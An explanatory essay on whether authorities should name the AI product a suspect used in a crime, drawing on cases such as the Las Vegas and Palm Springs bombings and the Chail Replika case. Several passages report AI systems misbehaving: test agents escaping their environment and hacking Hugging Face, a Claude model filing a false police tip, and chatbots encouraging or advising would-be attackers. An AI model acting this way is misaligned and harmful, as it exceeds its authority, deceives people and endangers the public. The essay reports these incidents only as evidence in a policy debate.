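# Should authorities name the AI product implicated in a crime?

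## What it means to name an AI product in a criminal case

In this debate, an official names an AI product by saying publicly that a suspect used that product, or a particular company's model, in a crime. The product may be a chatbot, an image generator or another AI system. The officials who make this decision are police, prosecutors, attorneys general, coroners and regulators ("the authorities"). Some name the product and others do not.

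Officials named the AI product after one American bombing in 2025 but not after another. On 1 January Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, set off an explosion in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. Six days later the Las Vegas sheriff, Kevin McMahill, told a press conference that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. According to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*, McMahill called it the first incident he knew of on US soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. In May Guy Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Federal prosecutors cited "records from an AI chat application" as their source on his research into explosives in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided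 Material Support*, a press release about a second man. CNBC's *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) pointed out that officials did not name the program.

Whether, when and on what conditions authorities should name an AI product depends partly on what naming it implies. Calling a product "implicated" in a crime means that a suspect used it, not that it caused the crime or that its maker is at fault. American criminal law clearly distinguishes a customer's misuse of a product from its maker's guilt. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for legal practitioners, concludes from past prosecutions of companies that knowing about customers' misuse is generally not enough to make a company an accomplice. Prosecutors have to show that the company meant to help. A company whose product was used by a suspect will therefore usually be an uncharged party, with no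 trial of its own at which to respond.

### From "AI" to a model version

The vaguest thing an official can say is that AI was involved. Police said a Montreal teenager arrested in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack had allegedly used "artificial intelligence", according to *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, an analysis from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague. "An AI chat application" is more exact because it gives the type of tool. An official can be more specific still by naming the deployer (the company that offers the app or service people use), the product, the developer (the company that trained the underlying model) or the version of the model.

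An AI product, its underlying model, the model's developer and the company that deploys the product can all have different names. ChatGPT's developer and deployer are the same company, because OpenAI trains the model and runs the app, but many other products involve separate companies. One example is Kumma, a talking teddy bear involved in a consumer-safety scandal rather than a crime. In November 2025, researchers at the Public Interest Research Group, an American consumer organisation, reported that the bear had told them how to light matches and had talked at length about sex. FoloToy, a toymaker in Singapore, deployed the product, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, as Landymore reported in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children*. An official with a complaint about the bear could have truthfully named Kumma, FoloToy, OpenAI or GPT-4o, and the public's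 anger would have had a different target in each case.

The AI model behind a product can also change. OpenAI cut FoloToy off, and the bear later ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, AFP reported. Anyone who still associated "Kumma" with OpenAI after the switch would have had the wrong company. The word "developer" can cause confusion too. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it had suspended "this developer", meaning FoloToy. AI companies often call anyone who builds on their models a developer, so an official who copies a company's wording can identify the wrong firm. Criminal sellers can also obscure which AI products they use. The law firm Alston & Bird describes a hacking toolkit that was marketed as a separate AI platform but ran on several commercial products,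 including Google's Gemini.

The same confusion has already arisen in a prosecution. In May 2024 federal prosecutors announced charges against Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man who they said had made thousands of sexually explicit images of children with "a text-to-image generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) model called Stable Diffusion". The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*, named neither a company nor a version. A spokesperson for Stability AI, the company most closely associated with the name, told reporters that the man was accused of using an earlier version released by another company, Runway ML, according to Richer (2024), in *AI-generated child sexual abuse images are spreading*. The two companies had designed the generator together, building on a project by researchers in Munich,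 according to the Washington Post's *In novel case, U.S. charges man with making child sex abuse images* (2024). Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its files, alter them and run them. Investigators said Anderegg had installed it on his own computer with add-ons for producing genitalia, so there was no deployer who could watch what he typed or close his account.

Some evidence suggests that the most exact level of naming matters most for safety. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute sent fourteen language models staged requests for help with fraud and identity theft. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) report that 5.6% of all responses contained material ready for a criminal to use. For models retrained to remove their safeguards (the training and filters meant to stop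 a product from helping with harm), the figure was 22.5%. The choice of model made more difference than the type of fraud or the wording of the request. The models they tested are no longer current, but if one model in a family has its safeguards and another does not, an official who gives only the family name leaves out the fact that best predicts how much help the suspect got. Mai and colleagues also complain that incident reports rarely specify the model at all.

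### What the product did

Readers learn little from a product's name unless they also know what the suspect used it for. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) summarises a rough scheme from Hayward and Maas (2021), which distinguishes crimes with AI, crimes against AI (such as corrupting a system's training data) and crimes by AI. The first group is arguably the most common, and it covers very different kinds of conduct.

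In the mildest cases, the suspect uses the product to look things up. Livelsberger asked ChatGPT how much explosive he would need, where to buy fireworks and how to get a phone without identifying himself. Sheriff McMahill said ChatGPT had helped Livelsberger build a device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had returned information already public on the internet and warned against illegal activity. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) treats the same conversations as a case of a chatbot helping to plan a crime. All three descriptions can be true, because planning includes looking up facts, but "planned the attack with ChatGPT" reflects worse on OpenAI than "looked up fireworks on ChatGPT."

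Encouragement is even harder to describe fairly. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow; he said he was there to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion he had created on an app called Replika, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) recounts that the chatbot replied reassuringly when Chail asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned. One psychiatrist thought that Chail, who was lonely and suicidal, would have been particularly vulnerable to such encouragement. But other replies had the opposite message, including one that his purpose was to live. Chail told police that he gave himself up because he remembered being told that. He had also bought the crossbow more than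 three weeks before he joined Replika. Saying only that a chatbot encouraged him would leave out those replies and the earlier purchase.

In other cases the AI system's output is itself the illegal object or the weapon. Anderegg's images are one example, and malicious code is another. Google announced in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that it had for the first time caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit (code that attacks a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about) that it believed was "developed with AI".

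The last category is agents, systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves. If a user orders an agent to commit a crime, there is still a human suspect. In the summer of 2026, however, AI agents being tested at OpenAI got out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and further incidents followed at other organisations. Johnson (2026) writes in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that the main US hacking statute fits these incidents badly because no human at the AI companies had asked for them, and the statute requires proof that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who once headed the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not look to the statute for a charge as it stands. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI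 employee" in the published accounts, they would read like an indictment with a confession inside. An official could give a full account of Livelsberger's actions in Las Vegas without naming ChatGPT, but in an agent case with no human suspect, an account that omits the company and its system has almost nobody left to name.

### Who speaks at each stage

Authorities can first name a product at the press conference, where whoever runs the investigation, usually a sheriff or police chief, decides what to say. No judge reviews the wording. Officials at this stage name companies quite freely. Fortune (2025) reported that on the day of the Las Vegas explosion, McMahill named Tesla and Turo, the app the driver had used to rent the truck, but withheld the driver's name until investigators could confirm who had died.

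The search warrant comes next, or sometimes earlier. An investigator gives the grounds in a sworn statement, which must identify the company that holds the data, and a judge decides whether to approve the warrant and whether to seal it from public view. In October 2025 a Forbes reporter found what he called the first known federal warrant asking OpenAI for user data, which had recently been unsealed. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, explains that agents wanted to identify the account's owner because the administrator of several child-abuse sites had described his ChatGPT use to an undercover officer. Nothing in her article suggests that ChatGPT had helped with the abuse, so a company's name on a warrant may mean only that it holds evidence. Warrants can also stay sealed for years. A 2023 warrant to Google in the investigation of the pipe bombs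 planted in Washington before the Capitol riot became public only in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026).

OpenAI (2025) requires a subpoena, court order, search warrant or equivalent before it gives user data to American authorities, except in emergencies. It received 71 government requests in the second half of 2024, by Pfefferkorn's count. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI reported 309, of which 75 sought the content of users' accounts. An official who has sent such a request knows whose product it concerns, so if that official later says "an AI chat application", they have chosen not to name the product.

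Prosecutors take the lead when a case reaches the charging stage. In a US federal complaint, an agent swears to the facts and a prosecutor files the document. An indictment is a set of charges that prosecutors draft and a grand jury approves. The prosecutors' office then writes its own press release, which can be more or less specific than the court papers, within professional rules on what prosecutors may say before trial. The two Justice Department releases already described came at this stage, and only one of them named a product.

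Once evidence reaches open court, the authorities lose much of their control over what becomes public. Prosecutors still choose which parts of a chat log, the stored record of prompts and replies, to put forward, but the defence can bring out others and reporters can repeat what they hear. Although Chail had pleaded guilty and there was no jury to persuade, the prosecution highlighted his Replika messages and shared them with journalists. Judges choose their own words at sentencing. In Chail's case, 21 months after his arrest and after six days of psychiatric evidence, the judge, Hilliard, introduced Replika by name and quoted both Chail's messages and the chatbot's replies.

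Authorities have a final chance to name the product when they close or review a case, and prosecutors can use it to clear a company as well as to criticise one. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors said they had found "no basis for criminal liability" on the car company's part, and the backup driver faced charges instead, according to Just Security. Coroners and regulators may also publish their own findings.

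Many cases never get through this sequence. Livelsberger shot himself and Bartkus died in his own blast, so neither could be tried. There is a federal complaint in the Palm Springs case because prosecutors charged another man, whom they accuse of supplying the chemicals. When an attacker acted alone and is dead, officials may name the product only at a press conference, which comes when investigators know least. McMahill's team had yet to recover data from a laptop, a phone and a smartwatch when he spoke.

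### Names that come from elsewhere

An AI product's name can become public even if the authorities don't announce it. Reporters read court files, as the Forbes discovery shows, and officials sometimes talk to reporters without permission. On the day of the Palm Springs bombing, an official who was not authorised to discuss the attack told the Associated Press about the suspect's online writings and his attempt to film the bombing, according to Fortune. The official did not name an AI product in that case, but someone could in a future leak.

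A civil suit against a company has to name it, and the plaintiff can be a public authority. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reported that Florida's 83-page complaint against OpenAI in June 2026, which also named its chief executive, Sam Altman, grew out of a criminal investigation tied to a shooting at Florida State University. Prosecutors can also address companies outside any single case. On 3 December 2026, a coalition of them wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others to ask for stronger safeguards against the planning of gun violence, according to the Associated Press' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

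A company can also name itself. Anthropic did this in a September 2026 report on hacking operations it had disrupted, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, as described in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026). A company that discloses first chooses which cases to report, how much detail to give and how to describe its safeguards' performance, instead of correcting or qualifying someone else's account, as OpenAI did in the Las Vegas case and Stability AI did in the Anderegg case.

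The public may learn a product's name even if officials withhold it, so their decision often affects who names it first and at what point in the case. A sheriff who names the product in the first week speaks with official authority but has incomplete evidence. If he waits, the first account may come from a plaintiff's lawyer, who has strong reason to exaggerate the product's role, or from the company, which has strong reason to play it down.

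## What authorities have named and withheld since 2025

Officials named the AI product in three of five prominent cases since January 2025, and each time it was ChatGPT. In the other two they used a general description.

| Date of statement | Place | Crime | Who spoke | Words for the product | Stage of the case | Did the name come out later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 January 2025 | Las Vegas, Nevada | Vehicle explosion outside a hotel | Sheriff Kevin McMahill | "ChatGPT" | Press conference; suspect dead | Already named |
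| 4 June 2025 | Palm Springs, California | Bombing of a fertility clinic | Federal prosecutors | "an AI chat application" | Complaint against an alleged supplier; bomber dead | Not in the Los Angeles prosecutors' release, as updated in November 2025 |
| December 2025 | Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania | Stalking | Federal prosecutors | "ChatGPT" | Indictment | Already named |
| 12 August 2026 | Acton, Massachusetts | Killing of a mother and son | District Attorney Marian Ryan | "ChatGPT" | Press conference on the day of the arrest | Already named |
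| August 2026 | Montreal, Quebec | Suspected plan for a school attack | Police | "artificial intelligence" | Arrest | Details still undisclosed in late October 2026, according to ICCT |

These cases all reached the news, so three out of five is not an estimate of how often officials name products. Headlines are also a poor guide to what officials said. CNBC's headline said the Palm Springs "suspects" used an AI chat program, but prosecutors attributed the research to the bomber, Guy Bartkus, and not to the man they charged. Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026) names the product in its headline, but the line beneath it, on what police say, mentions only an "AI chatbot" that helped write code and provided "coaching". The police may have named ChatGPT too, but the headline alone doesn't show that they did, so the Sydney case is not in the table.

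### Cases in which officials named ChatGPT

When McMahill named ChatGPT, the Las Vegas suspect was dead and nobody else faced charges, so there was no trial to protect. The FBI had already described the explosion as an apparent suicide, not terrorism. McMahill treated OpenAI much as he had treated Tesla and Turo, whose products the suspect had also used.

In December 2025 federal prosecutors in Pittsburgh obtained an indictment of Brett Dadig, who made podcasts and social media videos, on charges of stalking and threatening women in several states. The indictment names ChatGPT and reports that Dadig called it his "therapist" and his "best friend". In naming it, prosecutors were partly passing on Dadig's own account of his relationship with the product, but they could have written "an AI chatbot", as their colleagues in California had done six months earlier.

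Authorities named the AI product faster in Acton than in any other case in the table. On Tuesday 11 August 2026, police found a woman and her 14-year-old son dead at home. They arrested her other son, a 17-year-old, the next morning, and District Attorney Marian Ryan named ChatGPT to reporters that day. The teenager pleaded not guilty on Thursday, according to CP24's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT to create* (2026), a report by CNN. The causes of death were still pending.

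Ryan first described the teenager's use of ChatGPT as searches for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about killing his family, which sounds like research. She then described something closer to fiction writing, in which he invented characters, asked what would happen in different situations, and produced "the Gothic novel kind of stories". She said the stories "seem to appear to relate to" threats to his family's survival. Nothing in the remarks CNN quoted suggests that ChatGPT gave him a method or urged him on, though a reader who knew only that the suspect had "used ChatGPT" might assume either.

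Naming the product also linked the killings to an existing controversy. CNN's report described Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters and encouraged suicide, and quoted the company's general position on protecting minors. CNN had asked OpenAI about the Acton case two days after Ryan spoke, but the article includes no reply from the company about the case.

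### Cases in which they withheld the name

The Justice Department's public affairs office in Washington and the US Attorney's office in Los Angeles each published a release about the Palm Springs bombing. The sentence about the chatbot is identical in both, so the vague wording was probably not just one press officer's choice. Both releases summarise an affidavit filed with the complaint against Daniel Park, the man accused of supplying Bartkus with ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser ingredient that can also be used in bombs.

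The U.S. Department of Justice did not name the chatbot, but it was precise about almost everything else. It gave the dates of Park's stay at Bartkus's house and the weight of the chemicals, which was about 180 pounds in the first shipments and another 90 that Park paid for days before the attack. It also said that three days before Park arrived, Bartkus used the chatbot to look up how to make powerful explosions with ammonium nitrate and fuel. If prosecutors withheld the app's name to avoid helping imitators, publishing the ingredients was an odd choice.

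A better explanation may be that the chatbot was marginal to the charge. Prosecutors had to show that Park knowingly helped Bartkus, and the chat records mattered because they showed what Bartkus had in mind just before his guest came. That argument didn't depend on which company's chatbot he had used. The releases also don't name the seller of the ammonium nitrate or the company that carried it.

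A trial might have made the name public, but Park died in a federal jail in Los Angeles on 24 June 2025, less than three weeks after the announcement. The Los Angeles release, which the office last updated that November, still has the original phrase.

The Montreal police were even less specific, since "artificial intelligence" could mean a chatbot, an image generator or something else. ICCT wrote two months later that details of the case were still concealed. Canadian law generally forbids publishing the identity of a young person accused of a crime. That may have made the police cautious about everything connected with him, but it is not an obvious reason to withhold the name of software with millions of users.

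### A company as victim, and a company that named itself

Federal prosecutors have also left out an AI company's name when the company was the target of the crime. In April 2026 they charged a Texas man, Daniel Moreno-Gama, with throwing a Molotov cocktail at a chief executive's home in San Francisco and then trying to attack the company's headquarters. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) describes the victim as "the CEO of a major Artificial Intelligence ('AI') company". The release includes photographs of the suspect striking the building's glass doors with a chair, and quotes a document he carried that called for killing AI executives. It does not name the executive, the company, or the suspect's former college, to which he had emailed a version of the document.

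Prosecutors can't have withheld the company's name to spare it unfair blame, because nobody was blaming it. They may have wanted to protect the victim, although people who followed the news could easily have identified him. The college also went unnamed, which suggests that prosecutors routinely leave out names the case doesn't require. If the same habit explains the phrase "an AI chat application" in the Palm Springs releases, the AI company there got no special favour.

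A Philadelphia case shows that authorities can learn a product's name from its developer. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one incident in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and other reports, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

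Unlike the five cases, this incident had no human suspect. It also reversed the usual flow of information, because Anthropic had the evidence and the police depended on the company to learn what had happened on their own website. Anthropic identified the exact model version, which no official in the table did. It also gave the first assessment of the damage, which it called minimal.

### How many cases there are

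Researchers have begun to count crimes in which attackers used AI, but their totals measure different things. ICCT counts at least eleven plots since the start of 2025 in which terrorists and other extremists in Europe and North America used generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other material. Its October 2026 study analyses twelve violent plots in which the plotters got support from chatbots. The researchers focused on operational use, such as preparing an attack, and excluded the much larger body of AI-made propaganda.

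Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit organisation in London, reported a higher figure of more than 30 public cases in which AI had acted as an "operational assistant" in its July 2026 press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*. The organisation linked these cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools, to more than 70 deaths.

Much of the gap between the two counts probably comes from their scope. Tech Against Terrorism includes mass violence without a terrorist motive and isn't limited to two continents. It concluded that an al-Qaeda-aligned group had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. ICCT's regional limits would exclude that attack. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) attributes the finding to Tech Against Terrorism, so it is not a clear example of authorities naming a product. Neither count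 covers the full range of crimes in which officials have named a product, because stalking falls outside both definitions and the Acton killings probably do too.

The published totals, eleven tools across more than 30 cases, don't show in how many of these cases the public can identify the product. One attacker may use several tools, and several attackers may use the same one, so the product could be known in every case or in fewer than half. The July announcement gives totals but doesn't list the cases. The tally also depends on what officials choose to disclose. If police say only "artificial intelligence", as in Montreal, a researcher can count the case but can't add a tool to the total.

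Tech Against Terrorism says the cases are "linked to" more than 70 deaths. That figure counts people killed in the attacks and doesn't measure what AI contributed. By November, the Czech news site Novinky had reported it under the headline *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* ("AI helped with planning attacks. More than 70 dead confirmed"). "Confirmed" suggests a finding about cause that the organisation had not made. The article opens with the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. OpenAI had blocked the attacker's account eight months before the shooting but had not alerted the police. Tech Against Terrorism also has some interest in showing that the problem is large, because it released its figures alongside a new test of AI models that it hopes developers will use.

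The true number of cases is probably higher than either count. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, wrote in West Point's counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) that arrests and prosecutions citing an AI model are a "lagging indicator". They reflect conduct from months or years before and include only cases that ended in a charge. Some users will never appear in a Western court. ICCT describes interviews in which Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria told Cambridge researchers that they used chatbots to make their explosives more powerful and to improve their tactics.

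Research has also paid too little attention to operational planning, according to Small Wars Journal (2025), which found that much of the work on AI and terrorism had examined propaganda, bot networks and radicalisation. Governments may eventually publish their own assessments. In November 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to assess each year the threat from terrorist organisations that use generative AI, according to The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025). Such an assessment could easily leave out people like Livelsberger and Dadig, who belonged to no terrorist organisation.

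### What might explain who gets named

In the five cases, whether officials named the product corresponds most closely to the type of crime. Officials withheld the name in Palm Springs, where terrorism investigators handled the case, and in Montreal, where police suspected an extremist motive. They named ChatGPT in an apparent suicide, a stalking case and a killing within a family. A plausible reason is that terrorism investigators are often still looking for associates and tend to say little. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced Park's arrest, the head of the FBI's Los Angeles office was still asking the public for information.

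But five cases could fit this pattern by accident. Naming the chatbot also seems unlikely to have tipped off an accomplice, because the same release already described the chemicals, the shipments and the experiments in the garage.

Jurisdiction explains less. The US Justice Department named Stable Diffusion in the Anderegg case in 2024 and ChatGPT in Pittsburgh, but withheld the product's name in Palm Springs. Practice has varied even within one office. In June 2025 the Los Angeles prosecutors wrote "an AI chat application". In October they charged a man with starting what became the Palisades fire, and Justice Department officials said he had generated an image of a burning city on ChatGPT, the BBC reported. Montreal is the only case in the table from outside the United States, and one case is far too few to support a claim about how other countries behave.

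The stage of the case doesn't explain the difference either, since officials don't always become more willing to name a product as their evidence improves. In Acton, Ryan named ChatGPT a day after police found the bodies. In Palm Springs, prosecutors still withheld the product's name after 18 days, even though they had a sworn affidavit and the chat records.

The remaining possible explanation is the product's fame. ChatGPT is the only product officials named in these cases, for at least three possible reasons. It is so widely used that it would turn up often even if officials named every product they found. Officials may also be more willing to use a name their audience will recognise. And some may use the name loosely, since Small Wars Journal says ChatGPT has "become synonymous with" AI. It is impossible to tell these reasons apart without knowing which products officials left out. Officials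 in the Palm Springs case did not name the product Bartkus used, so if it was ChatGPT, its fame was not enough to make them name it.

Older cases suggest that a product needn't be famous for authorities to name it. A British judge named Replika in 2023, and American prosecutors named Stable Diffusion a year later, although neither was as well known as ChatGPT. Refusals by its competitors are also unlikely to explain why ChatGPT dominates the record. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* describes tests in which researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence. ChatGPT offered help in 61% of cases, but Google's Gemini gave similarly detailed advice, and the Chinese model DeepSeek gave extensive guidance on hunting rifles to a user who had asked about political assassinations.

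Some products are also harder for investigators to identify. Hadley points out that an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, running on a private computer, involves no account, logging or provider. Police would have to find traces of it on the suspect's machine, whereas with ChatGPT they can also send OpenAI a warrant. A ranking of dangerous products based on official statements would therefore put ChatGPT at the top partly because OpenAI keeps records.

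Who is speaking may matter as much as any of these factors. McMahill and Ryan, both elected local officials, used the product's ordinary name while answering questions in front of reporters. In the Palm Springs case, federal lawyers were writing a release and had time to replace the name with a description. Federal lawyers did name ChatGPT in the Dadig indictment, but the defendant there had made it part of his own story. After the Florida State University shooting, Florida officials opened an investigation into OpenAI itself, which they could hardly have done without naming the company.

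A written rule would make these choices easier to predict. It is unclear whether any police force or prosecutor's office has one specifically for AI products. The Palm Springs releases cite no such rule and give no reason for leaving out the product's name, and Ryan's quoted remarks give no reason for using the name. So a company that objects to being named, or a member of the public who wants to know which product a bomber used, has no stated standard to hold the officials to.

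## The three main positions

Officials who wanted a written standard could choose among three positions. The first is to name the product unless there is a specific reason not to. The second is to withhold the name unless there is a specific reason to give it. The third, conditional naming, is to name the product only when the case meets tests set in advance, usually after notifying the company. The default determines which officials have to explain themselves. The Palm Springs prosecutors would have had to tell the public why they wrote "an AI chat application" if naming were the norm, and the district attorney in Acton would have had to justify saying "ChatGPT" if withholding were.

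Much of the public debate about chatbots and crime is about whether AI companies should pay damages or be punished, not what officials should tell reporters. But both sides have given reasons that are relevant to naming the product, and public bodies have given others when explaining their own practice.

### Naming as the norm

The case for naming runs as follows:

1. The public has a right to know the facts on which authorities act in a criminal case, unless secrecy serves a specific purpose.
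2. The identity of the AI product is one of those facts, and users, parents, researchers and victims need it.
3. Officials already name other products that suspects use.
4. Officials should therefore name the AI product unless they can give a reason not to.

The right to know comes partly from open justice, the principle that courts should work in public so that anyone can check how they handle evidence and treat the accused. In the Chail case, the judge named Replika and quoted both sides of the conversation, so readers can decide for themselves whether "encouraged" fairly describes what the chatbot did. Nobody outside the Palm Springs investigation can make a similar judgment about Bartkus's chatbot.

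The principle of open justice supports naming the product in court more strongly than at a press conference, where nobody represents the company and no judge checks what officials say. But if officials had to wait for a trial, they could never name the product in cases like Livelsberger's, where the suspect is dead.

Users and parents want the name because they can't avoid a product they can't identify. In 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida shot himself after discussing suicide with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. A parent who heard only that "an AI chatbot" was involved could ban every chatbot, including the one a child uses for homework, or ban none. A parent who knew the name could ban only that app. The name helps less when competing products behave alike. In the tests by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Gemini gave advice about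 as detailed as ChatGPT's, so a family that switched from one to the other after a police statement might be no safer.

Researchers need names because they can't otherwise tell whether two incidents involve the same product. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of alleged harms and near harms, exists to make similar incidents less likely, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). It was modelled partly on the CVE program, a public list of known software flaws, and held more than 750 incidents by 2024. The AI Incident Database has also described a graph that links developers, deployers and alleged victims. Such a graph could show that harms from several deployers' apps involve the same developer's model, which is hard to see when reading incidents one at a time.

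Officials did not name the AI product implicated in the Palm Springs bombing, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1104* describes "an unnamed AI chatbot" and gives its developer as "Large language model developers". It lists Bartkus and Park as the deployers, presumably because the editors had no company to enter. These details would not help a researcher find a second attack involving the same product.

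The developer is unknown in almost half of reported incidents, according to an older version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*. Officials could fill only some of these gaps, because often they don't know the product either. The AI Incident Database lists a purportedly manipulated video of a Moldovan minister under *Unknown AI developers*, and a finished video may carry no trace of the tool that made it. Investigators who hold a bomber's chat records, by contrast, usually know where they came from.

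Researchers need more than the product's name. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says that incident databases depend mainly on news reports because they have nothing like aviation's system of official investigations. It also cites critics who say these reports contain too little information for developers to avoid repeating one another's mistakes. The databases differ in which parties they record. According to the comparison in *Why We Need to Know More*, the AI Incident Database has fields for a system's developer and the party responsible for it, while the AIAAIC Repository lists the operator. To serve both, an official would have to name the developer and the operator. The researchers' argument therefore supports fuller disclosure than most officials who name products now give.

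Victims also have a financial interest in the name, because it is hard to sue a company they can't identify. In April 2026 families of victims of the Tumbler Ridge school shooting sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that the company and ChatGPT were complicit in the attack, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. A week earlier James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting. He said "people need to be held accountable" if people at the company knew that such events might happen and "still turned to profit", according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Uthmeier has also pushed for a law that would make companies pay heavy fines and compensate victims when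 their chatbots are involved in crimes. Victims could not be paid under such a law until someone identified the company.

Authorities could tell those victims privately, though. The victims' argument supports a public statement mainly because it could reach people harmed in other incidents, who may not suspect a connection until they hear the product's name.

Finally, supporters of naming can argue that officials should treat AI products as they treat other products. Police routinely give the make of a suspect's car or gun, as the Las Vegas sheriff did with the Tesla. The clearest contrast is the Montreal case, where the Royal Canadian Mounted Police named the messaging app but not the AI product. They said in a single sentence that the teenager had allegedly used "artificial intelligence" to plan an attack and had posted threats on Telegram, according to La Presse Canadienne's *La GRC arrête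 un jeune de Montréal* (2026). They didn't give a reason for the difference, though they may have had one, since other people could have seen the Telegram posts and come forward as witnesses, while a conversation with a chatbot usually has no other readers.

Treating AI products like other products doesn't always mean naming them. The Palm Springs prosecutors didn't name the other businesses in the case either. The reasons for naming other products also may not apply to AI. Police often describe a car because they want the public to look for it, but the public can't recognise a fugitive by the chatbot he used.

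### Withholding by default

The opposing case starts from how little the name may tell the public:

1. Very large numbers of people use the same few general-purpose AI products, so the name says little about a crime.
2. Naming can damage a company that has no trial at which to answer, advertise a harmful service, or give away part of an investigation.
3. Officials should not publish a detail that explains little and can do harm.
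4. They should therefore leave the name out unless they have a specific need for it, such as warning the public of a continuing danger.

OpenAI has argued that a general-purpose tool explains little about a crime. After Uthmeier announced his investigation, its spokesperson Kate Waters told reporters that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). She said that it had given factual answers the suspect could have found in public sources, and that it was "a general-purpose tool" with hundreds of millions of users. Waters was disputing blame, not asking officials to withhold the product's name. If she is right, however, the public learns about as much from hearing that a suspect used ChatGPT as from hearing that he used a search engine.

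In TechRadar's *I won’t provide instructions, tactics, or advice*, the technology columnist Lance Ulanoff writes that using a chatbot to plan a crime "is ultimately no different than Googling" how to dispose of a body. He points out that police have used people's Google searches as evidence for years, usually without anyone accusing Google of abetting the crime. When he asked ChatGPT about a murder case in Tampa, its reply included the line "The content of the questions matters more than the tool". Ulanoff found the reply somewhat defensive. The line is a fair summary of the argument, but it is not independent support because it came from the product under discussion.

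This argument is about what the name reveals about the suspect, but the name may also reveal something about the product. It is unremarkable that a suspect used ChatGPT, but it would matter a good deal if ChatGPT had answered a question that its competitors refuse. Mai and colleagues found differences between models in their fraud tests, which are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI tools are all much alike.

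The comparison with Google also fits some uses better than others. It fits Livelsberger, who mostly looked things up, but fits Chail poorly, because a search engine doesn't reassure a man who says he wants to kill the Queen. Ulanoff himself acknowledges that a chatbot that can sound like a friend may get people to say more. In the Florida State case, the parties disagree about which kind of use it was. Waters describes factual answers, while Uthmeier alleges that ChatGPT gave the suspect "significant advice", according to KEYT. Naming the product can't settle that disagreement, though the chat log might.

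Critics of naming can also object that the most popular product will be named most often, whether or not it is the most dangerous. Suppose product A has 500 million users and product B has 50 million, and that one in ten million of A's users commits a crime with its help, and two in ten million of B's do. Officials who named the product in every case would name A 50 times and B 10 times. A would look five times as dangerous, although B's users were twice as likely to commit such a crime. Readers could misread real incident counts in the same way. Among the ten developers most often reported since 2015, MIT put OpenAI first with 14% of incidents and Meta second with 10%. OpenAI's numbers rose sharply in 2023, just after it released ChatGPT. More users, more press attention and weaker safeguards could each have caused that rise.

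Supporters of naming could reply that the solution is better statistics, which nobody can compile if authorities withhold product names. That is true, but a sheriff who names a product at a press conference doesn't also say how many people use it.

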